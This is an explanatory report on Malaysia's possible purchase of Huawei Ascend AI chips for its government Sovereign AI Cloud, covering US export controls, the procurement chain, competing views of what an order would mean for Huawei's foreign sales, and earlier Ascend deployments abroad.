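# What Malaysian adoption of Huawei AI chips would mean for Huawei's overseas Ascend business

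## Malaysia's government AI project and the Huawei chips it may use

Malaysia's government has allocated 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) to the Sovereign AI Cloud, a planned state-controlled computing service for artificial intelligence. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the government was leaning toward AI chips from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company (the story also ran in Deccan Chronicle as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). The Trump administration opposes such purchases. Huawei wants customers for these chips outside China, and an order from a foreign government would give it an example to show other buyers. By early December 2026, neither Malaysia nor Huawei had announced an order.

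### AI chips and American controls on them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the calculations that train and run AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers, and using it means multiplying those numbers by others billions of times. An ordinary processor does a few of these multiplications at once, while an accelerator does thousands. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia.

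Training builds a model. Chips process huge quantities of text or other data and adjust the model's numbers after each batch, so that its predictions slowly improve. A large model can occupy thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Inference uses the finished model, whose numbers no longer change, to answer users' questions. A single request needs few chips, but a service with many users may need a great many. A ministry that wants to search its own files with an existing model needs inference capacity, while a country that wants to develop its own language model from scratch also needs training capacity.

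Export controls restrict who may receive certain goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules on AI chips. Some of these rules apply even when both parties are outside the United States. Fortune (2025) described the American aim as keeping a competitive edge over China. US officials also cite the military uses of advanced AI.

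Malaysia matters to this policy because Chinese companies can use chips there that they cannot import. Fortune relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said at the time that it was verifying the matter. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia.

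Huawei's AI accelerators are called Ascend and include the 910B, the later 910C and the newer 950 line. Huawei also sells the chips inside complete systems. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reports that one of these, the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, holds up to 384 of the 910C chips. Programs use the chips through a software layer called CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, so software written for one company's chips needs adapting to run well on the other's. Huawei developed Ascend under years of US restrictions on the foreign tools it needs for production, and its chips still trail Nvidia's. In May 2025, a Huawei representative said the company had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none (Taipei Times, 2025).

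### The Sovereign AI Cloud

Anwar Ibrahim, the prime minister and finance minister, announced the cloud on 10 October 2025 when he presented the 2026 budget to parliament. He said the communications regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), would develop it "with an investment of RM2 billion", according to the speech as carried by Bernama, the national news agency. The Ministry of Finance's budget summary gives the same figure but does not break it down into chips, buildings, power, software and staff. The $494 million in the headlines is therefore the price of a whole computing service, and Huawei's share would be smaller.

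The sum for the cloud is large by the standards of Malaysian AI spending. The same section of the summary lists 18 million ringgit for the National Artificial Intelligence Office, which handles AI talent and governance. But the cloud accounts for less than half of one per cent of the total budget of 470 billion ringgit.

Anwar gave parliament a legal reason for the project, citing the US Cloud Act and saying, "We can no longer rely on the old ways" (The Star, *RM5.9bil allocated for R&D, development in the AI sector, says PM*, 2025). Under that law, American courts can compel US technology companies to hand over electronic data even when they store it overseas (Kannan, *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push*, 2026). The government wants to keep its sensitive data, including military and intelligence material, out of the law's reach. Anwar has called the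 law unreasonable and added, "how does one argue with President Trump?" (SAYS, *Malaysia Could Become First Country To Choose HUAWEI AI Chips*). The project also has an industrial aim, as Sinar Daily's *MCMC to build RM2 billion 'sovereign AI cloud'* lists better national AI capabilities among its purposes, alongside data sovereignty.

The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, restated the case a year later, in a television interview on 14 October 2026. According to Astro Awani's *Awan AI Berdaulat, Internet lebih luas pacu kedaulatan digital negara*, he said that some countries have policies and laws that make public clouds (computing services that a company rents to any customer) not very safe for classified information. The government had therefore decided to build its own cloud and was carrying out the plan. MCMC and the Communications Ministry would run it. In that account, Fahmi mentioned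 neither Huawei nor any other chip supplier.

Malaysia's government still welcomes American technology companies. The budget summary lists a $2.2 billion Microsoft cloud region and a $2 billion Google data centre in Selangor among the country's secured investments. The government also wants a separate place for files it would rather not keep on American clouds.

Anwar's reasoning about the Cloud Act also leaves the choice of chip open, though it is a good argument for a Malaysian operator. The law applies to companies that hold data, and a chip seller does not normally hold the data its customers store or process. A Malaysian operator could in principle run the cloud on Nvidia chips, keep the files in Malaysia and still address the worry Fahmi described.

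### Who would choose the supplier

Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked telecommunications company, won a public tender to manage the project's backbone infrastructure, according to Kannan. Its cloud network already uses Huawei equipment, but its existing AI computing service runs on Nvidia hardware, so its record with suppliers doesn't clearly favor either company. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* also describes Telekom Malaysia as the project's manager.

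On paper, responsibility for the project runs from the Communications Ministry through MCMC to Telekom Malaysia. The Digital Ministry, a separate department under Gobind Singh Deo, has a say in AI policy but does not appear to be in charge of the project. Gobind said in October 2025 that the 2 billion ringgit would go through MCMC, Bernama reported.

Another project in the same budget, the planned SALAM undersea cable between peninsular Malaysia and the states of Sabah and Sarawak, gives some idea of how such a contract works. MCMC was also in charge of SALAM, for which the budget summary likewise shows 2 billion ringgit. According to Tanner's *TM Tech accepts offer to build Malaysia's SALAM subsea cable*, MCMC issued the notice of approval that made a wholly owned Telekom Malaysia subsidiary the official service provider. If the cloud follows that pattern, Telekom Malaysia would be MCMC's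 contractor and could well be the company that signs an order with Huawei.

However, the government may be the one choosing the chips, even if Telekom Malaysia signs for them. Bloomberg's sources said the government was weighing the hardware, even though Telekom Malaysia already had its role. They also said the government was considering a further tender in which Nvidia and its American rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) could compete, which would make little sense if the contract had given Telekom Malaysia the choice of chips. The officials due to discuss the matter in Washington in September came from the National Security Council, which the prime minister's office heads.

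No public document names the body that would make the final decision on chips. Most likely, MCMC and Telekom Malaysia would handle the procurement, and Anwar's office would approve or stop a Huawei order because it controls both the budget and the security council. Huawei has some standing with Anwar's circle. In July 2026, Malaysia's National Cyber Security Agency signed a memorandum with the company, in Anwar's presence, on cryptographic tools, shared intelligence, joint research and training (ChinaTechNews, *Huawei Inks Deal for Crypto Tools and Infrastructure Build-out with Malaysian Government*, 2026).

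### What Bloomberg reported in September 2026

Almost everything known about the Huawei option comes from one Bloomberg article, published on 7 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, its reporters, Faris Mokhtar, Mackenzie Hawkins and Niki Koswanage, relied on people familiar with the matter who were not authorised to speak publicly. Bloomberg's opening sentence describes Malaysia as "leaning toward" Huawei. In the next sentence, Bloomberg attributes a slightly weaker claim to its sources, that the government is "seriously evaluating" Huawei's hardware as the backbone of the project.

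The chip under evaluation was the Ascend 910C. Stan calls it Huawei's marquee product and notes that the newer 950 line was still in limited production. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS named the 910C among the chips whose use may violate US export rules. Bloomberg's sources could not say how many chips Malaysia would buy, and nobody had signed an agreement.

*Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian translation of much of the article, says that the prime minister's office, the Digital Ministry and Huawei did not answer requests for comment, which is weak evidence either way. The list does not include the Communications Ministry or MCMC, the two bodies that Fahmi later named as running the cloud.

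Many outlets carried the story within days, but it rests on Bloomberg's reporting. Wang, Telecompaper and Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) all credit Bloomberg, and Stan states that The Next Web had not verified the report. Kannan cites unnamed sources, who are probably the same people Bloomberg spoke to, since the details match closely. Bloomberg is a well-resourced newsroom, and its account of the private deliberations has three reporters behind it and gives specific details about the chip, the operator and the planned talks. The report is decent evidence that officials were considering the 910C in early September, but much weaker evidence that they would go on to buy it.

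A single anonymous source familiar with conversations inside Anwar's administration told Bloomberg that the government regards any decision on the matter as purely commercial. The account came shortly before a planned trip to Washington, when Malaysian officials had good reason to make the choice sound routine. It is also hard to reconcile with the project's stated purpose of escaping a foreign law and with the National Security Council's planned role.

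If the wish to protect classified files determines only who runs the cloud, then the choice between Huawei and Nvidia depends on factors such as price, delivery and the equipment Telekom Malaysia already knows. Semafor points to Huawei's steep discounts at a time when a worldwide shortage of memory chips has made computing expensive. Those discounts would matter to a buyer with a fixed budget of 2 billion ringgit. But a low price would not address the objection of US officials, who hold that equipment from an untrusted supplier is a security risk wherever it handles sensitive government data. According to Kannan, the United States was preparing its own hardware and financing packages for developing countries, which suggests that some in the administration also took the commercial contest seriously.

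### The position in early December 2026

As of early December 2026, Malaysia's government had not announced a supplier for the Sovereign AI Cloud, publicly denied Bloomberg's report, or opened the second tender that Bloomberg's sources described. Fahmi's interview of 14 October shows that the government was still pursuing the project a year after the budget speech.

Official statements since then have been about the wider dispute over chips. On 18 November, with new US restrictions on the way, the government said that data centres in Malaysia must comply with US rules on AI chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Those data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, roughly 200 times the cloud's budget, and many of them depend on American chips.

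Anwar took a different tone in an interview with the South China Morning Post, which The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (2026) summarised on 24 November. He said Malaysia would respect a condition the United States placed on an American company's exports to China, because that was a matter between the company and its government. "But that will not preclude our decision to work with the Chinese," he added. He denied tilting toward China, though he generally found Beijing easier to deal with. The summary contains nothing about the Huawei purchase. His remarks neither rule it out nor commit him to it, and they fit the commercial framing of September, in which Malaysia deals with each supplier on its own terms.

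Domestic pressure concerns the data more than the chips. Chung (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Ahli Parlimen gesa kukuh kedaulatan data susulan risiko keselamatan*, that two members of parliament, one from the opposition and one from the government, had called the spread of AI a major concern, mainly because of where the data ends up.

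## Three views of what a Malaysian order would do for Huawei

If Malaysia bought the chips, Huawei would earn part of the cloud's budget. Analysts, officials and executives disagree about what else it would gain. Some expect a first foreign sale to open an export market. Others say Huawei is so short of chips that a Malaysian order would probably remain an isolated sale. Another possibility is that the order would mainly change what Washington offers Malaysia and other governments in its position.

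Most of these people were writing about something other than Malaysia's cloud. The most detailed arguments about Huawei's exports concern Egypt, where the company bid in August 2026 to build AI data centres for the government. Others come from an older American debate over whether Nvidia should sell advanced chips to China. Supporters of those sales tend to stress Huawei's strength, since a strong Huawei suggests that export controls have failed, while opponents tend to stress its weakness. Both sides have a policy reason to interpret a Malaysian order as support for their position.

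### An order that opens an export market

Bloomberg's September article, as carried by Deccan Chronicle, said a Malaysian purchase would be "a major victory for Chinese AI technology". Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* that Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal. Stan argues that a completed sale to Egypt would prove that foreign demand exists and that Huawei can now supply it. Malaysia could provide the same proof as a reference customer, an early buyer whose working installation a supplier can show to later ones. A government using Ascend hardware for classified files is a stronger recommendation than a company trying out a few servers.

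Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, makes the fullest case that each completed project makes later sales easier. In the Washington Examiner's *America's sanctions are now China's Huawei sales pitch* (2026), he argues that a first project trains workers, sets software standards and creates maintenance agreements and political relationships. He says Huawei built its telecoms business in the developing world this way. In Malaysia, Telekom Malaysia's engineers would presumably learn CANN and adapt their programs to it. They would then have a reason to buy Ascend again, because moving to Nvidia would mean adapting the programs a second time. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, adds that the company selling the chips may go on to supply the cybersecurity systems, the upgrades and the next generation of hardware.

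Stout concedes that Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's in speed, software compatibility and energy efficiency, but argues that a first replacement often needs only to meet the customer's immediate requirements. Revenue, operating experience and feedback from developers then help improve the product. Stout's example is the Chinese company Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 model comes close to leading Western models on some benchmarks and runs efficiently on Chinese-made infrastructure.

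On this view, American restrictions speed up the process in two ways. They push China to build its own chip industry, as Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued. They also make American chips slow and uncertain to obtain, which leads foreign governments to look for another supplier. Azzam, a Middle East analyst whom Alhurra quotes on the Egyptian bid, thinks the restrictions could lead developing countries to buy whatever non-American systems are available, even weaker ones.

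Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known holder of this view. In May 2025 he called the export controls "a failure", according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), which also pointed out that Nvidia benefits directly from fewer restrictions. The trade site GamesBeat quotes him as saying that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". By May 2026 he was saying this had already happened. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*, a Fox Business report on an interview with him, quotes him as saying that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and says he described it as exporting its technology to the rest of the world. That was premature as a description of the Ascend business, since Stan found three months later that Huawei had yet to complete a foreign sale.

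Two Trump administration officials have argued along similar lines. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister said Ascend chips would power a national AI programme, but her office soon retracted the remark. David Sacks, then the president's AI and crypto adviser, wrote in response that "the full Chinese stack is here", meaning Chinese chips and models sold together. He added that the administration was lifting Biden-era limits on chip sales "just in time", the Taipei Times reported. In another post, he acknowledged that the planned number of chips was small but took the plan as a sign that China intended to export. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, has compared the contest to Huawei's earlier success in selling 5G networks.

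AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* reports Kratsios's comparison but disputes it. Many Western companies run Chinese open-source models on American chips, so buying a country's chips does not necessarily lead to using its models and applications. This is a good objection to the idea that one purchase would draw Malaysia into a whole Chinese system, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that engineers who have adapted their software to Ascend will find it easier to buy more Ascend chips.

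Huawei would also need enough chips to serve the customers who followed Malaysia. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), forecasts that Chinese factories will be able to print millions of high-end chip dies (the silicon pieces inside finished chips) in 2026 using older machines. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that China's supply of AI chips could exceed domestic demand by 2028, according to the hardware site Wccftech. AEI's policy conclusion is the opposite of Huang's, as it wants the United States and its allies to cut off sales and upgrades of the older machines.

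Huawei has said little in public about what a foreign sale would do for it, and it declined to comment on the Egyptian bid. According to Stout, its chairman has said that American controls did little to hold China back. The closest Chinese version of the argument about restrictions is a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, which warns that under the emerging American licensing system, a country's ability to build digital infrastructure may depend on White House approval. That is a reason to want a second supplier, though the commentary is about American policy, not Huawei's sales.

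### An order that remains an isolated sale

The evidence for a more modest reading comes mainly from two defenders of export controls. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire, was published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. *AI and the American Dream* is David Feith's June 2026 testimony to the Senate banking committee, given as a fellow of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organisation. Both wrote before Bloomberg's report on Malaysia's cloud, so the conclusion that a Malaysian order would be a one-off is an inference from their premises.

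They start with the quality of the chips. McGuire estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expected the gap to widen because US and allied controls keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. He also pointed out that, under Huawei's published plans, the 950 chips due in 2026 would have less processing power than the 910C. A buyer who can get Nvidia chips would then have little technical reason to choose Ascend, and Huawei would have to compete on price. The steep discounts Semafor reported might win the order, but would reduce what Huawei earned from it.

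Quantity matters more to the argument. McGuire judged China's output too low to supply large data centres at home and overseas. The chips the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates alone in 2025 had about half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei would make in China that year. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) likewise expected Chinese factories to produce less than half of what a new US rule would let China buy from Nvidia. McGuire also cites a June 2025 Commerce Department estimate of Huawei's output that was lower than the figures from people familiar with the company's plans.

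Chinese companies want these chips too. Feith cites public complaints from leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek that a shortage of advanced chips is holding them back. He also suggests some officials in Beijing may want to force Chinese AI developers to rely on Huawei. If they succeed, every Ascend chip sent to Malaysia will leave one fewer for Chinese developers, making a second or third foreign order harder to justify.

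Feith rejects the claim that American controls created this competitor. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable controls, he told the senators, and its drive for self-reliance began before the chip restrictions. Loosening the controls, he argued, would therefore "subsidize" Chinese chipmaking. This is a reasonable answer to Huang, who is talking about sales to China, but it doesn't address Stout's point about buyers elsewhere. A government that has waited months for an American licence may turn to Huawei whatever the origins of China's chip industry.

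Huawei does not have to match Nvidia's total output to fill one government's order. Even a small producer can set aside a few thousand chips for a sale that Beijing values politically. The shortage argument is much stronger for later orders. If Malaysia's installation worked well and five more governments asked for the same, Huawei would have to turn some of them away or take the chips from its Chinese customers. The Malaysian project could therefore succeed and still be an isolated sale.

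### An order that changes what Washington offers

A government can also benefit from a Huawei bid without wanting Huawei's chips. It tells the United States that it may buy Chinese chips, and the United States responds with faster access to American chips or better terms. Huawei gets publicity and perhaps a small contract, while most of the money goes to Nvidia and its partners. If Malaysia did sign with Huawei, the main effect would be on the offers the United States then made to other governments.

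Nobody has made this argument in full about Malaysia. The closest version is about Egypt. Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* notes that an American counteroffer would give Cairo more leverage, because it would have competing bids from two technology ecosystems. Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that neither Cairo nor Beijing is looking for exclusivity in their wider relationship. This matters because a government already committed to one side would have nothing to bargain with.

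The argument assumes that the US government cares enough to respond and that access to American chips is negotiable. The State Department did respond in Egypt, where it began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Adeli argues that access had become negotiable by 2026. The Biden administration had planned a fixed ranking of countries, but its successor bargains with governments one at a time. In July 2026 it moved the United Arab Emirates into the same preferential group as core US allies.

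The buyer also has to prefer American chips once the terms improve. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that Egypt announced a $1 billion data centre built on Nvidia technology soon after Huawei's bid and the American response. Lee concludes that China's technology ties in the region are broader than they are deep. The Egyptian case is the best evidence for the bargaining view, although the order of events alone does not show that Huawei's bid led to the Nvidia deal.

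Malaysia's possible second tender and its officials' planned trip to Washington fit the same pattern. The US Commerce Department already had an export programme to discuss with them. In its market guide for Malaysia, the department's International Trade Administration invites American companies to put together "full-stack AI export packages" of hardware, software and services. But Stan noted in August that the programme had not yet produced a deal.

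The anonymous claim that Malaysia sees the decision as purely commercial is weak evidence against a deliberate plan to extract concessions. A government that was bluffing would be unlikely to admit it, and a government can get a better American offer through an ordinary competition even without planning to.

### The questions of fact that divide them

Some of this disagreement is about policy and will outlast any Malaysian decision. The rest turns on five questions of fact.

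Bloomberg described Malaysia as the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. If that is right, Huawei would gain its first government reference customer, and its reputation abroad would depend heavily on whether that one installation worked. If other governments already use Ascend chips, the Malaysian order would be less significant, but it would be harder to argue that the sale was isolated.

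AEI and McGuire point to different answers on whether Huawei can supply the chips and then supply more. This is partly because AEI counts the dies that Chinese factories could make, while McGuire estimates the computing power of finished chips. A die becomes a usable accelerator only after Huawei has packaged it with high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, so Huawei could have plenty of dies and still be short of finished chips. Filling a first order would also be weak evidence that Huawei could fill later ones.

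**Does US law deter buyers?** Bloomberg reported that some Trump administration officials saw Malaysia's retreat in 2025 as a sign that their warning had worked. Stan wrote in a separate report on Malaysia that, as of September 2026, no government had openly refused to follow the warning. If the law deterred every buyer, Huawei would have no export market, and threatening to buy from Huawei would be useless in negotiations. Azzam says tighter American rules could also interrupt deliveries or software updates after a customer's data centre has opened.

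Malaysia gains from bargaining with Washington only if Washington can offer access to American chips. In late November 2026, as new US licence rules took effect, Nvidia halted chip shipments to Malaysia and three of its neighbours, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, told buyers that Nvidia would block their orders, according to a Financial Times report relayed in ChinaTechNews' *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026). Nobody outside the companies knew how long the halt would last. A long halt would strengthen Stout's argument that American delays create customers for Huawei, while a quick exemption for the Malaysian government's own cloud would look more like the bargaining Adeli describes.

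**Would other governments follow?** Huawei has promoted the 950 chips in South Korea, and the head of its Latin American cloud business has said the company is studying whether to sell them there, according to Stan. Signed orders from other governments would be the clearest sign that Malaysia had opened a market. But governments might keep inviting Huawei to bid and then sign with Nvidia, in which case Huawei's export revenue would stay small despite its sales efforts.

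## Whether Malaysia would be the first government to choose Huawei's AI chips

Bloomberg's claim that Malaysia would be first covers only known cases. Telecompaper's summary kept that qualifier, but Stan dropped it and wrote that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones before. The qualifier matters because a government that fears an American penalty has a reason to buy quietly.

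People could mean at least four things by calling Malaysia first. One is that nobody had installed Ascend chips outside China before, whoever owned them. Another is that Huawei had never sold them to a foreign government. Bloomberg's version is that no other government had openly chosen Chinese chips over American ones. The most ambitious claim is that no other country had built a national flagship project on Ascend. Malaysia could be first in one of these senses but not in another. A private company's test server would count as an installation but not as a government sale, and a country that bought one Huawei machine and one Nvidia machine could have an Ascend flagship without rejecting American chips.

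### The Skyvast announcement of May 2025

In April 2025 Huawei's Malaysian subsidiary signed a memorandum of understanding with Skyvast, a private Malaysian company, to promote "Sovereign AI Cloud infrastructure" built on Ascend chips. Huawei's press release, carried in News Hub Asia's *Huawei Malaysia forms AI collaborations with local players*, called this the first deployment of Ascend outside the Chinese market. Skyvast would look for customers in Malaysia and the rest of Southeast Asia. Malay Mail (2025) reported that Gobind, the digital minister, and the governor of the Chinese region of Guangxi witnessed the exchange of documents. The project is separate from the government's own Sovereign AI Cloud, which Anwar announced six months later.

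On 19 May, the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched the Skyvast project in Kuala Lumpur as the country's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure. According to the Taipei Times, her prepared remarks said that Malaysia would be the first country to activate Ascend servers "at national scale" and would deploy 3,000 units by 2026. Fortune (2025) reported a more modest claim from the same launch, that Malaysia would be the first in its region with a complete sovereign AI system.

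The equipment Teo launched that day was much smaller. She said the initial cloud ran on eight Ascend chips, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*. She did not specify the Ascend model. W.Media's *Malaysia caught in crosshairs of US* (2025) identifies the equipment as a single server, the AlterMatic DT250, hosting a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The article lists the Prime Minister's Office, the Communications Ministry and a public university among the early adopters.

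The 3,000 planned "units" were individual chips, enough to fill 375 eight-chip servers. Newswav's *Malaysia launches strategic AI infrastructure with global ambition* describes a phased rollout of 3,000 chips, and W.Media also counts individual processors. If "units" had meant servers, the total would have been 24,000 chips. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* says $60 million of the project's budget was for the chips, or about $20,000 each. The article's yearly schedule is muddled, with 500 chips due "this year" and 2,000 in 2025 although the launch took place in 2025, but it still reaches 3,000 by the end of 2026.

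Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei on 20 May without giving a reason. Huawei told Bloomberg that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. On 21 May, the trade ministry said the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the Skyvast-Huawei initiative, according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025). The ministry said the initiative was not part of a national technology programme or an agreement between governments. It added that any project of such significance would have to go through legal, operational and reputational checks. It promised full compliance with applicable export control laws and reaffirmed Malaysia's "sovereign right" to set its own policies.

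The ministry was probably right that the project was not formally a government programme, since it was based on a memorandum between two companies and no government contract has come to light. But officials had promoted it until the White House noticed. One minister witnessed the agreement, a deputy minister launched the project, and the prime minister's office was among the early adopters.

Huawei's denial is harder to reconcile with a working Ascend server. Developing Telecoms pointed to the April memorandum, but that was an agreement to promote the chips and did not commit anyone to buy them. The server may have come from another company, possibly Leadyo Systems, a Chinese chip-validation company that was Skyvast's partner in the 3,000-chip plan. Leadyo's chief executive said at the launch that "we, and even Huawei" had selected Malaysia as the first country for the technology. If Leadyo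 had lent or resold the server, Huawei could truthfully say it had sold nothing in Malaysia, but this is a guess, and the origin of the eight chips remains unknown.

There is no public sign that the other 2,992 chips arrived. A July 2025 Bloomberg article, republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), described the project's status as unclear. *VSTECS-Skyvast to drive sovereign AI infrastructure distribution in Malaysia*, an undated report in The Malaysian Reserve, describes Skyvast's appointment of a national distributor for its AI computing services but does not mention Huawei. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported that Egypt would be the first publicly confirmed foreign buyer of Ascend chips, according to Channel Insider. Bloomberg would be unlikely to report that if thousands of the chips were known to be running in Malaysia.

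### Offers to the Gulf states and Thailand

Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had also offered the 910B, by then an older chip, to potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. The quantities were in the low thousands, and none of the offers had led to a final deal.

Potential buyers in the Emirates, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, had shown no interest in Huawei's AI chips. The status of talks in Thailand was unclear. Saudi Arabia looked the most promising, because one person described talks there as advanced and named the state data and AI authority as a possible buyer, though the authority said only that the matter was outside its current scope.

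Both Gulf states were planning much larger purchases of American chips. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). A few thousand 910Bs would have added little computing power to those purchases and could have put the American approvals at risk. Saudi Arabia may still have bought some, but no completed sale has been reported.

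Huawei was not offering the 910C for export in 2025. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Bloomberg that supplies were too limited and that Huawei was reserving the chip for Chinese companies. Foreign customers could instead get remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a system in China built from 910Cs. This would not work for Malaysia's cloud, because the classified files would have to be sent to a Chinese data centre. If Malaysia does receive 910Cs, Huawei will be exporting a chip that it would not export a year earlier.

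### Ascend chips inside other companies' services

A government can also use Ascend chips without buying them from Huawei. In June 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) was supplying governments and state-owned companies in Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. Reuters (2025) reported that the products included "private hardware in partnership with Huawei". This hardware may well contain Ascend chips, so some foreign government could have been running them before Malaysia considered its cloud.

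OpenAI competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making Chinese advances look alarming. Its description also covers a range of products and customers, so it does not establish that any particular government received a Huawei machine. Zhipu's later work in Malaysia is inconclusive too. Pandaily's *Zhipu Advances Malaysia’s Sovereign AI Initiative* (2026) reports that the company announced around the start of 2026 that a national platform offering its models to government, business and universities had gone live. The article describes the software but not the chips it runs on, which could be Nvidia's.

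Huawei could also deploy Ascend chips abroad through its own cloud business. In June 2026 Mark Chen, the head of Huawei Cloud in Latin America, told the South China Morning Post that the company was studying whether to run its newest Ascend chips in its services there. He gave no timeline and said the 950 family was still in the early stages of deployment in China. Huawei would own the chips and rent time on them to customers, who could include governments. That would count as an installation abroad, but not as a sale of chips.

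In South Korea, Huawei has been courting companies. Its local president said in 2025 that it would offer them "a second option beyond Nvidia" (Financial News, 2025). TrendForce, citing the Korean newspaper ETNews, said Huawei would launch the 950PR, the 950DT and a large system built from them there in the fourth quarter of 2026. The system can link 8,192 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*. By early December, neither the launch nor a Korean customer had been publicly confirmed. Huawei had also presented the large system at a trade show in Barcelona in March, calling it "a new option worldwide" in a press release, but it named no foreign buyer (Huawei, 2026).

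### Brazil's two supercomputers

Brazil has the strongest rival claim to being first. On 20 August 2026, eighteen days before Bloomberg's report on Malaysia, the Brazilian government announced about 2.3 billion reais ($444 million) of spending on AI. Ayres reported for Reuters that 1.3 billion reais (roughly $250 million) of this would pay for a supercomputing project in Rio de Janeiro with Huawei and the Chinese AI company iFlytek. The project's main purpose is to develop large language models. Brazil's national education and research network will carry it out, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026).

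Brazil's government has publicly committed to a named Huawei project, which Malaysia's has not. The machine would presumably use Ascend chips, since those are Huawei's AI accelerators, but the model and number are unconfirmed. Bloomberg described Egypt as the first confirmed export about a week after the Brazilian announcement, so it apparently did not regard Brazil as a confirmed sale of Ascend chips.

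Brazil also took care not to choose between China and the United States. The other billion reais will go to a second supercomputer through a tender, and The Next Web's *Brazil is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American* (2026) says Nvidia will probably supply it. The government said its strategy was "not to depend on a single company, technology or country". According to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil to order two supercomputers, one from each superpower*, the science minister, Luciana Santos, said Brazil had rewritten its national AI plan, which originally provided for one machine, so that it could buy one from each country. Huawei seems to have obtained its half through a partnership, without having to compete against an American bid for the same machine.

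Outside Egypt, the public record of offers, plans and possible installations looks like this:

| Buyer or user | Chip | Quantity | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvast, Malaysia | Ascend, model unspecified | 8 at launch; plan for 3,000 by 2026 | Launch in May 2025; no sign of the remaining chips | Developing Telecoms, W.Media |
| Potential buyers in the UAE | 910B | Low thousands | No interest as of July 2025 | Advisor Perspectives |
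| Saudi Arabia, possibly its data and AI authority | 910B | Low thousands | Talks "advanced" in July 2025; no known deal | Advisor Perspectives |
| Potential buyers in Thailand | 910B | Low thousands | Unclear | Advisor Perspectives |
| Foreign users of CloudMatrix 384 | 910C | Remote access only | On offer in 2025; chips stay in China | Advisor Perspectives |
| Governments and state companies in five countries, through Zhipu | Huawei hardware, chip unconfirmed | Unknown | In supply by June 2025, according to OpenAI | Reuters |
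| Huawei Cloud, Latin America | 950 family | None yet | Under study in June 2026 | South China Morning Post |
| Companies in South Korea | 950PR and 950DT | No known orders | Launch due in late 2026 | TrendForce |
| Brazil's research network | Presumably Ascend, model unconfirmed | Unknown; budget of 1.3 billion reais | Government announcement in August 2026 | Ayres, Forum Macao |
| Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud | 910C | Unknown | Under evaluation in September 2026 | Wang |

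### Which claims hold, and what they are worth to Huawei

Malaysia's cloud probably would not be the first Ascend installation outside China. If Teo described the eight-chip server correctly, the cloud would not even be the first in Malaysia. This matters little commercially, because a buyer can learn almost nothing from one small server about running thousands of chips. The server does show that the chips can run a model abroad, but that was never seriously in doubt.

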